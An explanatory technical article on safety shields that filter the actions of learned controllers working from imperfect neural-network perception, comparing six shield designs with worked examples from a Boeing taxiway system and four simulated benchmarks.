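# Evaluating Safety Shields for Controllers That Act on Imperfect Perception

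## What is a safety shield, and how can perception errors defeat it?

A safety shield is a run-time filter between a controller and the machine it steers. At every step the controller proposes an action, and the shield allows or blocks it. The controller is often a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), which has no guarantee of how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The shield is simpler, and it works with any controller. Engineers compute it from a model of how the machine moves and a list of states the machine must never enter. Its decisions are safe "within the assumed model" (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*).

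Most shield designs assume that the machine's true state is known. A deployed machine must estimate its state from sensor data, increasingly with a neural network, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Evaluating a shield under perception errors means finding out how much protection it still provides when the estimate is wrong.

In 2015, Bloem and co-authors proposed attaching a computed shield to a system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, for a learner that receives the true state at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the requirement that violations never happen. Its shield blocks an action only if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest action available.

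### One control step on a taxiway

Boeing has an experimental system that uses a neural network called TaxiNet to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's control loop and is the source of most of the numbers below.

A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet turns the picture into two numbers, the distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees. A further step sorts these into coarse classes, five for position (far left, left, centre, right, far right) and three for heading (left, straight, right). The resulting pair is the reading, for example "right of centre, heading straight". The controller uses the reading to propose going straight, turning left or turning right.

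The shield then checks the proposed action, and the aircraft executes it if the shield allows it. When the shield blocks an action, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces it with a random choice among the actions the shield allows. The aircraft moves to its next state and the camera takes another picture. The run fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

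In this loop, the controller and the shield both have only the reading to work from, while the aircraft's motion depends on its true state.

### States, readings and beliefs

The standard model of the aircraft's motion is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. That chance depends only on the current state and action. There are sixteen states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and one for failure. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) models some wind and actuator error by having the aircraft execute the commanded action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05.

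A partially observable Markov decision process adds a finite set of readings and a perception model Z(o | s), the probability of reading o when the true state is s. This one table stands in for the camera, the weather and the network together, so nobody has to model what a taxiway looks like in the rain. Păsăreanu and colleagues filled theirs in by counting. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and tallied its answers. For heading, the shares were:

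| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Over all the images, the network identified the correct heading class 70% of the time and the correct position class 62% of the time. It is good at left headings and poor at right ones, which the paper suggests may be because of where the camera sits.

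With the true state hidden, the most that software on board can compute is a belief: a probability b(s) for every state, given all the actions and readings so far. Each step updates the belief by Bayes' rule, in two moves. The prediction pushes the old belief through the dynamics:

y(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The correction weights each state by how well it explains the new reading o, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

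b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · y(s′) / Σᵤ Z(o | u) · y(u)

For example, suppose the aircraft is known to be right of centre and heading straight, and the controller commands "straight". With probability 0.9, the aircraft obeys and stays in the same class. With probability 0.05 it veers left to the centreline, heading left, and with probability 0.05 it veers to the far right, heading right. TaxiNet's next reading is "right of centre, heading left". Păsăreanu and colleagues treat position errors and heading errors as independent, and their tables give a new belief of 95.1% right of centre and heading straight, 3.7% on the centreline and heading left, and 1.1% far right and heading right. The probability of a straight heading rises from 90% to 95.1% even though the network reported a left heading, because the dynamics make a left heading unlikely, TaxiNet often mistakes straight for left, and the reported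 position fits the straight-heading state best.

### Building a shield for perfect perception

A perfect-perception shield is a map Ω that assigns to each true state the set of actions allowed there. One way to derive it starts from a safe set C. It is not enough for C to leave out the failure states. A car heading for a cliff, in an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, has to brake long before the edge, so C must also leave out states from which the failure can no longer be prevented. Scarbro and Mangal require that every state in C has some policy that keeps the system inside C, for a chosen number of steps, with at least a chosen probability. The shield then allows an action if the chance of still being in C one step later is at least γ:

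Ω(s) = { a : Σ T(s, a, s′) over all s′ in C ≥ γ }

On the taxiway, all fifteen non-failure states can serve as C when γ is 0.9, because each of them has at least one action that passes. The interesting states are at the edge. This is the chance of still being on the taxiway, at a legal angle, one step after each command from the far right, calculated from the transition rules of Scarbro and colleagues:

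| True heading, at far right | Command left | Command straight | Command right | Allowed at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | straight, right |
| Straight | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | left, straight |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | left |

Choosing γ involves a compromise even without perception error. At γ = 0.95, the shield would allow no action for an aircraft at the far right and heading right. At γ = 0.9 it allows one, but the risk accumulates, and the rule alone guarantees only a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of getting through twenty steps. Heck and colleagues proved that, in general, once a specification tolerates some probability of failure, no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

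### What a misreading does

The most direct way to use Ω on a real aircraft is to look up TaxiNet's reading as if it were the true state. If the aircraft is at the far right, heading right, only "left" is safe. But if TaxiNet returns "far right, heading left", the shield looks up the wrong row of the table. It then blocks "left" and allows "straight" and "right", each of which ends in failure 95% of the time.

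A misreading can therefore cause a missed danger, where the shield allows an action it would have blocked given the true state, or a needless block, where it forbids a safe action. Here it causes both at once. Needless blocks often do little harm. An aircraft right of centre and heading straight can take any of the three actions safely, so if the network reports a left heading, the shield blocks "left" but still allows two safe actions. At the far right, the same kind of error blocks the only safe action.

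The shield often misses danger in this example. When an aircraft is at the far right and heading right, the lookup shield forbids "straight" only if TaxiNet reads both position and heading correctly. TaxiNet recognises the far-right position in 35.6% of cases and the right heading in 51.6%. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance of reading both correctly. In the other 82% of cases, the shield would let the aircraft drive straight off the taxiway.

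Whether it does so depends on what the controller proposes, and the controller works from the same reading. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a fixed table of rules as their controller. Given "far right, heading left", it proposes "straight", which is sensible because an aircraft pointing left will drift back towards the centre. The shield allows "straight" for the same reason. Checking the controller's rules against all fifteen possible readings shows that the lookup shield never blocks a proposal, because every proposal is safe in the state that the reading indicates. When the aircraft is actually far right and heading right, about 20% of readings lead this controller to command "straight" or "right", and the shield allows all of these commands.

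So the shield adds no protection for this controller, although it could stop one that proposed actions at random. How much a shield appears to help in a test depends partly on whether the controller's mistakes come from how it chooses actions or from inaccurate readings.

### When no action is left

A shield can guard against perception errors by allowing an action only if it is safe in every state the aircraft might plausibly be in, but this rule can leave the aircraft with no allowed action. Suppose the aircraft is at the far right and could be heading left or right. If it is heading left, the safe actions are "straight" and "right". If it is heading right, the only safe action is "left". No action is safe in both cases, so the shield blocks all of them.

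More computing power would not help, because the information is missing. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) restates an old condition from control theory that situations a supervisor cannot tell apart must not require conflicting decisions. This condition fails at the edge of the taxiway whenever the heading is uncertain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) likewise warn that a shield designed only to avoid bad states may block all actions.

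Scarbro and colleagues end a simulated run when it gets stuck and count it separately from a failure. A real aircraft might then take another picture, stop, or call a human operator, but their model does not cover what happens next. The separate count matters for reading any result in the field, because a shield that blocks every action at the first step has a failure rate of zero.

### Why the proof does not settle the matter

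Shields attract interest largely because they come with safety proofs. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure under perfect perception. Suppose the shield allows an action only if the best possible later actions would keep the risk of failure within a fixed look-ahead to at most λ. If the starting state is safe and the system never gets stuck, then the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, whatever the controller proposes. The proof assumes that the shield receives the true state at every step. In their experiments the shield receives a network's output instead, and they say the theorem is "not applicable" to those experiments.

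The basic difficulty in evaluating these shields is that the proof assumes a fixed level of accuracy in the readings, which the test has to vary. The proof also doesn't give the rate at which protection should decline as the readings get worse. An evaluator has to measure that decline, which requires a source of wrong readings.

The usual source is a perception model like the table above, which adds its own assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are representative and that the mix of images stays the same over time. The second assumption is questionable. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), by Watson, Alur and colleagues, splits the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table for each, so that the error rates in the analysis change with the light.

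A shield that tracks a belief makes this worse, because it too needs a perception model, for the Bayes update. Carr and colleagues call knowledge of the exact probabilities "a strong assumption", and their shield does not need them. If an evaluator uses the same table to generate perception errors and to update the shield's belief, the shield has exactly the right error rates, which no aircraft on a real taxiway will have.

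## How do the competing shields decide which actions to allow?

A perfect-perception shield Ω lists the allowed actions for each true state. When the true state is hidden, a shield needs a rule for turning an uncertain estimate of the state into a list of allowed actions. Researchers have tested at least six such rules.

The current-reading, single-belief, envelope and sampled-belief shields all use probabilities. They give each action a score, which is the total belief in the states where Ω allows that action:

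φₐ(b) = Σ b(s) over all s with a ∈ Ω(s)

The shield allows the action if the score reaches β, a threshold that the engineer sets, for example 0.9. The four designs differ in which belief, or how many beliefs, they put into the formula. The support shield and the conformal shield have no such threshold. They work from a set of possible states and treat every state in it alike, however unlikely.

Scarbro and Mangal, who compared all six, give a small numerical example. A system has two states and never moves between them. One action is safe in state 1 and unsafe in state 2. Before the latest reading, the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading o then arrives, which has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The action's score is the updated belief in state 1, the only state where it is safe. Scarbro and Mangal apply the example only to the envelope shield,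 but the same numbers can test the other rules. Where a rule needs a single probability for the reading, the calculations below use the midpoints, 0.8 and 0.3.

### Current-reading shield: no memory

The current-reading shield, which Scarbro and Mangal call "Observation", starts afresh at every step. It assumes that all states are equally likely and applies Bayes' rule to the latest reading:

b(s) = Z(o | s) / Σᵤ Z(o | u)

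In the example, this gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, so the shield allows the action at a threshold of either 0.6 or 0.7.

This is already better than a lookup shield, which treats the reading as the true state. If an aircraft is certainly at the far right of the taxiway, only its heading is in doubt, and TaxiNet reads "straight", a lookup shield would allow "left" and "straight". But by the heading error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured, the true heading is straight with probability 62%, right with 34% and left with 4%. "Left" is safe if the heading is straight or right, so it scores 96%. "Straight" is safe if the heading is left or straight, so it scores only 66%. At β = 0.9 the shield therefore allows "left" and blocks "straight", which would take a right-heading aircraft off the taxiway.

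If TaxiNet reads "left" instead, "straight" scores 92%, "right" 70% and "left" 30%. At β = 0.9 only "straight" passes, which is the wrong action in the 8% of cases where the aircraft is really heading right. At β = 0.95 no action passes, so the aircraft is stuck.

The current-reading shield needs Ω and a table of reading probabilities. It doesn't need a model of how the aircraft moves, because it makes no predictions. However, it ignores the history, so an aircraft that has drifted right for three steps gets the same starting assumption as one that has just left the centreline. The uniform prior is also a strong assumption, because a competent controller keeps the aircraft near the centre and makes the edge states rare.

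### Single-belief shield: one running estimate

The single-belief shield replaces the uniform prior with the belief from the previous step. It updates that belief by prediction and correction and compares each action's score with β.

In the example, let the belief in state 1 before the reading be 0.4, the bottom of the range. The update gives

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

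The shield allows the action at a threshold of 0.6 and blocks it at 0.7. Its score is lower entirely because of the prior, since the earlier evidence slightly favoured state 2. With a prior of 0.6, the score would have been 0.80, and this shield would have been more permissive than the current-reading shield. Memory gives a shield more information, which can make it either more or less cautious.

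This design needs an initial belief, the transition probabilities T and a complete table Z. If all three are right, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current state. But the shield ignores how well the engineers know the entries in Z, so it treats an entry of 50% the same whether it comes from four images or four thousand.

The resulting overconfidence can build up over several steps. Suppose the reading o arrives three times in a row in the two-state example, starting from a belief of 0.4 in state 1. With the point estimates 0.8 and 0.3, the belief rises to 0.93, and the single-belief shield allows the action at β = 0.9. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, which the ranges permit, the correct belief is only 0.78. The update also treats every reading as an independent draw from the table, so it counts three pictures taken facing the same low sun as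 three separate pieces of evidence.

### Support shield: possible states only

The shield of Carr and colleagues avoids the problem of inaccurate probabilities by not using any. It tracks the belief support B, the set of states that remain possible. After action a and reading o, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : Z(o | s′) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

This shield can drop the probabilities because it enforces specifications under which the probability of ever reaching a bad state is exactly zero. A possible state therefore matters whether its probability is 49% or 0.01%. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this to compute the shield. In that paper, a belief is winning if some policy, starting from it, reaches a goal with probability one and a bad state with probability zero. Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning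 or both not, so the method only has to classify the supports, which are finite in number.

The number of possible supports is finite but can be very large. Sixteen states have 65,535 non-empty subsets, and each further state roughly doubles the number. Junges and colleagues therefore build the set of winning supports, called the winning region, in steps. They use a solver for logical formulas to find a simple policy that leads safely to the goal from some new group of states. They add the supports that this policy covers to the region, let later policies finish by switching to this one, and run the solver again. If the search ends before finding every winning support, the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so only the largest winning supports need to be stored. Junges and colleagues report that the method copes with models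 that have billions of supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes the growth in the number of supports as exponential in the number of "aliased" observations, those that several states share, and uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of the supports.

All of this happens before deployment. At run time, the shield allows an action only if the resulting support lies in the winning region for every possible next reading.

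In the two-state example, both states could have produced the reading, so the support is {1, 2}. If "unsafe" means that the action can lead from state 2 to a bad state, the shield blocks it and has no threshold to relax. It would block the action even if the belief in state 2 were one in a million.

Unlike the support shield, the other five start from Ω, whose construction assumes that the controller will see the true state from the next step on. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the local guarantee they aim for, which is that a safe continuation exists "assuming perfect perception in the future". A shield built on Ω can therefore allow an action that leads somewhere harmless but so ambiguous that no action is acceptable at the next step. The support shield avoids this because its winning region accounts for future uncertainty as well as present uncertainty. From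 every support in the region, at least one action stays inside it, so a controller that starts there always has an acceptable action. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also requires the region to be "productive", meaning that every support in it has some path to the goal that stays inside. This rules out a region where the machine can stay safe only by never reaching the goal.

The shield of Carr and colleagues needs only the graph of the model, meaning which transitions and readings are possible. They prove that extra transitions in the graph are harmless if the aim is only to avoid bad states, but this guarantee does not cover a graph that omits a real transition. Omissions are a risk when the graph comes from data. In the TaxiNet images, for example, the network never read a left heading as right, so a support shield built from those counts would drop "heading left" from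 the support whenever the network reported "right". If the network actually makes this error 0.5% of the time and the sample missed it by chance, the shield will sometimes rule out the aircraft's true state.

Zero risk can also be unattainable for reasons unrelated to perception. In the taxiway dynamics that Scarbro and colleagues used in 2025, the aircraft turns right with a probability of at least 5% whatever the command. Three right turns in a row take it past its heading limit from any starting state, so no state is winning, even with a perfect camera. Scarbro and colleagues note that the probability of failure for a system like this is often one over an unlimited run, and they prefer guarantees that cover a fixed number of steps. The finite models in Scarbro and Mangal's 2026 tests remove this obstacle because the actions that Ω allows never lead out of the safe set.

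### Conformal shield: a calibrated set of states

The conformal shield also allows an action only if it is safe in every state in a set, but it gets the set from a single picture. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single best guess with a set of guesses that contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which Scarbro and colleagues apply to the taxiing network.

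The network gives every class a softmax value, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability and may be badly wrong. To correct for this, the engineers set aside n labelled images that the network never saw in training. For each one they compute a score of 1 minus the softmax value of the true class, so that a high score marks a bad mistake. They choose a coverage level κ, for example 0.95, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)κ⌉, rounding up. Call it q. For a new image x, the prediction set contains every class y whose softmax value f(x)ᵧ is high enough:

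C(x) = { y : f(x)ᵧ ≥ 1 − q }

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, C(x) contains the true class with probability at least κ. This holds even if the network is poor, although the sets will then be large.

The shield then intersects the lists of allowed actions:

allowed(x) = the actions that belong to Ω(s) for every s in C(x)

The taxiing aircraft's network outputs position and heading separately, and the shield considers every pair of a position from one set and a heading from the other. Suppose the position set contains only "far right", and the heading softmax values are 0.70 for left, 0.25 for straight and 0.05 for right. With q = 0.90, the cut-off is 0.10 and the heading set is {left, straight}. The action "straight" is safe for both headings, so the shield allows it. With q = 0.96, the cut-off drops to 0.04, the heading set also includes "right", and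 no action is safe for all three headings.

The two-state example contains no softmax values, so they have to be supplied. If the network gives state 1 a value of 0.73 and state 2 a value of 0.27, a cut-off of 0.30 leaves {1} and the shield allows the action. A cut-off of 0.20 leaves {1, 2} and the shield blocks it. The coverage level κ decides the outcome, and β plays no part. (A cut-off above 0.73 would leave an empty set, which an implementation has to treat separately, because every action is trivially safe in all the states of an empty set.)

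High coverage levels depend on very few images. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 simulated images and kept 825 (15%) for calibration. At κ = 0.95, q is the 785th smallest calibration score. At κ = 0.995, the highest level they tested, it is the 822nd, so the fourth-worst mistake in the calibration data determines how large the sets are in every later run.

The guarantee is also an average over all states, so coverage can be lower in some of them. If one image in five shows an aircraft at the far right, coverage could be 75% there and 100% everywhere else, and the overall figure would still be 95%. A missed state does the most damage at the edge. One remedy is to calibrate each class separately, but this needs more data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) notes that a class with fewer than 1/(1 − κ) − 1 calibration examples ends up in every prediction set.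 At κ = 0.995 the minimum is 199 examples. If the five positions were equally common, 825 images would supply only 165 for each, so the position set would always contain all five.

Scarbro and colleagues saw an advantage in not needing a model of how states give rise to images, which they considered infeasible to write down. The belief-based shields avoid this too by using a perception model, but the conformal shield doesn't need a perception model, transition probabilities at run time or an initial belief. It needs Ω, the network's softmax values and labelled images that resemble those it will process. This resemblance is hard to ensure because the shield changes which states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for future work.

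The conformal shield discards all earlier readings. It also discards the softmax values of the states in its prediction set, so a state that was barely included can rule out an action as effectively as the state with the highest softmax value.

### Envelope shield: every belief the data permit

Like the single-belief shield, the envelope shield uses the history and the probabilities, but it also accounts for the uncertainty that shield ignores. It tracks a region of belief space that contains every belief consistent with the data. It allows an action only if the action's score reaches β for every belief in that region.

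**From counts to intervals.** The starting point is the same tally of readings that produces an ordinary perception model. For a true state s, let n be the number of labelled images and k the number that the network read as o. The point estimate is k/n. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown proportion:

Z⁻(o | s) = the α/2 quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution

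Z⁺(o | s) = the 1 − α/2 quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

The upper end Z⁺ is the true rate at which a count of k or lower would have probability α/2, and the lower end Z⁻ is the true rate at which a count of k or higher would have that probability. For any sample size, the interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. Scarbro and Mangal chose it over the narrower Wilson interval, which can fall short of its stated confidence in small samples and for rates near 0 or 1.

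If a reading never occurred in n images (k = 0), its interval runs from 0 to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). With 100 images and α = 0.05, the envelope shield therefore allows for the reading at a rate of up to 3.6%, whereas a support shield built from the same counts would treat it as impossible.

To be confident in the whole table at once, the engineer has to divide the permitted error among its entries. The taxiway model has 16 states and 16 readings, so its table has 256 entries. Splitting a total error of 5% equally among them raises the upper end of the interval for a reading that never occurred in 100 images from 3.6% to 8.8%. Wider intervals make the shield stricter. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this division is wasteful because the entries for one state come from the same images and have to sum to one. They note that a joint confidence region could be tighter.

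The requirement that probabilities sum to one tightens the intervals slightly at run time. In the two-state example, the original interval for the reading o in state 1 is 0.65–0.95. The only other reading has an interval of 0.10–0.30, so o must have probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The same reasoning for state 2 narrows the interval from 0.10–0.50 to 0.20–0.40.

**Updating a set of beliefs.** The shield now needs the lowest and highest beliefs in state 1 that the ranges permit. The belief is lowest when the prior is lowest, the reading is as unlikely as possible in state 1, and it is as likely as possible in state 2:

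0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

The opposite choices give 0.54 / 0.62 = 27/31, or about 0.87. The new range for state 1 is therefore 0.54 to 0.87, which becomes the prior range for the next step. The action's worst-case score is 0.54, so the envelope shield blocks it at both 0.6 and 0.7.

With two states, it's easy to see which combination is worst, but with more, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. The prediction step keeps a convex set convex (free of dents and holes) because it only mixes probabilities in fixed proportions. The correction step can introduce dents because it multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain number and then divides by an uncertain total. The number of corners to track also grows quickly. With sixteen states, one reading allows up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of interval ends for each corner of the old set,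 and every new corner can branch again at the next step.

**Turning the update into linear programs.** Scarbro and Mangal settle for a simpler region that is certain to contain the exact set. They find it with linear programs, problems that maximise a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard solvers find the exact optimum of such problems reliably. The predicted probability y(s) of each state is already linear in the old belief. With w(s) standing for the uncertain probability of the reading that arrived, the correction is

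u(s) = y(s) · w(s)

b′(s) = u(s) / Σᵣ u(r)

The first line multiplies two unknowns, and the second divides by a sum of unknowns.

For the product, the method uses McCormick bounds. If y lies between L and U, and w lies between w⁻ and w⁺, then u = y · w must satisfy four linear inequalities:

u ≥ L·w + w⁻·y − L·w⁻

u ≥ U·w + w⁺·y − U·w⁺

u ≤ U·w + w⁻·y − U·w⁻

u ≤ L·w + w⁺·y − L·w⁺

The first inequality comes from multiplying out (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, which holds because neither bracket can be negative, and the others are derived the same way. The program replaces the exact equation with these inequalities. For state 1 in the example, y runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and w from 0.7 to 0.9. At the midpoint, y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the true product is 0.40 and the inequalities allow anything from 0.39 to 0.41. They allow only the exact product at the corners of the ranges, and the slack between the corners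 grows as the ranges widen.

The method handles the division with Charnes–Cooper scaling, which multiplies every unknown by a new unknown t = 1 / Σ u(r). The scaled values of u sum to one, so they are the updated belief. Each old constraint stays linear, with its constant term multiplied by t. The scaling is exact. In the example, the worst case has u = (0.28, 0.24), which sums to 0.52, so scaling by t = 1/0.52 gives (7/13, 6/13).

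Each program finds how far the set of updated beliefs extends in one direction. Scarbro and Mangal use the simplest directions, which give the highest and lowest probability of each state, so their envelope is a box. With sixteen taxiway states, this takes 32 programs per step, plus the preliminary ones that supply L and U. For each action, one more small program then finds the action's lowest score in the box. Solving all these programs makes the envelope shield by far the slowest of the six.

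In the two-state example, the box gives the exact answer because the worst case lies at a corner. In larger models, it discards how the states' probabilities depend on each other. Suppose there are four states, an action is safe in states 1 and 2, and only two beliefs are possible: (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2). The action scores 0.8 under both. The box keeps only the range of each state's probability, so it also contains (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.2), where the action scores 0.6. At β = 0.7, the envelope shield would block the action even though it passes under both possible beliefs.

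The method is also cautious in letting the reading probabilities change from step to step, within their intervals. Suppose the two-state system next produces its other reading. If one fixed but unknown table governs both steps, the lowest possible belief in state 1 after the two readings is 0.20. The envelope shield can combine a probability of 0.7 for the first reading in state 1 with 0.1 for the second, although no single table contains both figures, so its lower bound falls to 0.13. Scarbro and Mangal let the probabilities vary so that the guarantee would hold even if the error rates shifted during a run, and because a fixed table would force the shield to reprocess the whole history at every step.

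The box contains every belief that the intervals permit, so the shield may block an action unnecessarily but will not allow one that fails the exact test. The shield's safety theorem depends on this property, as well as on correct transition probabilities, a correct initial belief and intervals that contain the true reading rates. If the labelled images come from a sunny week, the intervals will be narrow and centred on that week's error rates, and the method does not widen them when it rains.

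### Sampled-belief shield: a cheaper search for the worst case

The sampled-belief shield, called "Fwd-Sampling" in the 2026 comparison, searches for the worst case by sampling. It maintains up to 500 individual beliefs. At each step it draws 100 sets of reading probabilities from within the intervals and uses them to update the beliefs by the ordinary Bayes rule. It then gives each action the lowest score it receives under any of the resulting beliefs.

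The sampled-belief shield needs the same inputs as the envelope shield and solves no linear programs. It samples only beliefs that could occur, so it avoids the box's artificial combinations, but a finite sample can miss the worst case. The exact worst-case score is therefore at least the envelope shield's score and at most the sampled one. Because the sampled-belief shield may allow an action that the exact rule would block, it doesn't have the envelope shield's guarantee.

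How much this matters depends on how close the threshold is to the true minimum. In the two-state example, if the prior and both reading probabilities are drawn evenly from their ranges, about 2% of draws put the belief in state 1 below 0.6. Five hundred draws will almost certainly include one of these, so at β = 0.6 the sampled-belief shield will block the action, as the envelope shield does. At β = 0.54 the envelope shield still blocks it, because the true minimum is 7/13, or about 0.538. Fewer than one draw in a million falls below 0.54, so the sampled-belief shield would almost certainly allow it. A sixteen-state model has many more numbers to draw than the three in this example, and a draw gets near the minimum only if all the unfavourable values come up together.

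### The same action under all six rules

| Shield | Score for the action | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reading | 0.73 | allowed | allowed |
| Single-belief (prior 0.4) | 0.64 | allowed | blocked |
| Sampled-belief | slightly above 0.54 | blocked, almost certainly | blocked |
| Envelope | 0.54 | blocked | blocked |
| Support | none; both states possible | blocked | blocked |
| Conformal | none; depends on κ | allowed if the set is {1} | allowed if the set is {1} |

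At β = 0.5, every shield that has a threshold would allow the action, and the support shield would still block it.

The probability that the action is safe could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.87, depending on the true prior and the true reading rates, so the numbers alone don't show which decision is right. The envelope shield has blocked a good action at β = 0.7 if the probability is 0.87, but if it is 0.54, the current-reading shield has allowed an action that is only slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe.

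The same β is also stricter in some designs than in others. A single-belief shield at 0.7 requires a 70% chance of safety according to its best estimate, while an envelope shield at 0.7 requires 70% under the least favourable belief in its box. To allow this action, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 0.64 for the single-belief shield and to just under 0.54 for the envelope shield. A test that runs both at the same β therefore compares different levels of caution as well as different methods.

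## Which test systems are used, and what does each one test?

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated systems, chosen to vary the problem size and the number of states that share a reading.

| System | States | Readings | Steps per run | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 20 | the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 | the agent enters an obstacle cell |
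| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 15 | the cart or the pole passes its limit |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | the rover hits an obstacle, or runs out of fuel away from a station |

TaxiNet is the taxiing aircraft. In Obstacle, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with very little information about its position. In CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Scarbro and Mangal divide each of these four variables into three ranges, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states plus one for failure. In Refuel, a rover moves around a 7 × 7 grid with seven possible fuel levels, which gives 343 states plus one for failure.

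In these models, the actions that Ω allows never lead out of the safe set, so every failure in the tests comes from imperfect perception. The results are therefore easier to interpret than those from the 2025 taxiway, where random steering errors could also cause failures.

The controller has no destination to reach in these tests. It earns a reward of 0.1 for each step it survives and 10 for lasting until the end, and it loses 10 if it fails. A safe completion therefore means only that the system survived for the set number of steps.

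### How much one reading reveals

The number of possible readings limits how often anyone could guess the state correctly from a single reading. If n states are equally likely and there are m possible readings, the best strategy picks one state for each reading, so it is right at most m/n of the time. This limit is 6% for Obstacle, 8% for Refuel, and 100% for TaxiNet and CartPole, which have as many readings as states.

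CartPole comes close to its limit. Scarbro and Mangal deliberately degraded its perception, but a reading still almost identifies the state. TaxiNet falls far short. The share of correct guesses is

(1/n) · Σₒ maxₛ Z(o | s)

This comes to 35% with the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured, if all fifteen non-failure states are equally likely. The network has a label for every state, but it gives the same label to pictures from several states. It labelled 63% of the pictures taken left of centre as "centre", along with 38% of those from the far left. It put 6,548 of the 11,108 pictures in the centre class, and only 53% of those belonged there. Its errors are mostly in the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and it placed the aircraft on the wrong side in only eight pictures.

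The shield only needs to find an action that is probably safe, without having to guess the state. The motion rules of Păsăreanu and colleagues make it possible to check how often TaxiNet's readings allow this. For eleven of the fifteen readings, the current-reading shield can find an action with a score above 95%. The other four all report a left heading, and their best actions score between 90% and 92%. The shield should therefore never get stuck at β = 0.85, but at β = 0.95 it should get stuck as soon as it receives one of those four readings. An aircraft heading straight on the centreline produces one of them about a quarter of the time, so at β = 0.95 it would almost never complete twenty steps without the shield getting stuck. These calculations fit Scarbro and Mangal's results, in which the shield got stuck in none of its runs at β = 0.85 and in 91.5% of them at β = 0.95.

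Scarbro and Mangal suggest that how informative the readings are explains much of the difference between their four systems, but they don't measure informativeness. The best available action score for each reading would be a good measure, since it depends on the shield's decision as well as on the sensor.

### TaxiNet: from an airport to sixteen states

TaxiNet is the only one of the four with perception data from a real engineering project. Boeing supplied Păsăreanu and colleagues with the network, the labelled pictures and the safety limits. Scarbro and Mangal also cite X-TaxiNet, a related learning environment for aircraft operations from 2018.

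The network has 24 layers. Its position estimates are off by 1.2 metres on average, and its heading estimates by 7.9 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted its outputs into classes because their controller works in discrete steps. If the five position classes are equally wide, each covers 3.2 metres, so the average position error is about a third of a class's width. But the network outputs the wrong class 38% of the time, because a small error near a boundary can change the class. The network is most accurate near the centreline, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to its training, where the aircraft mostly followed the line.

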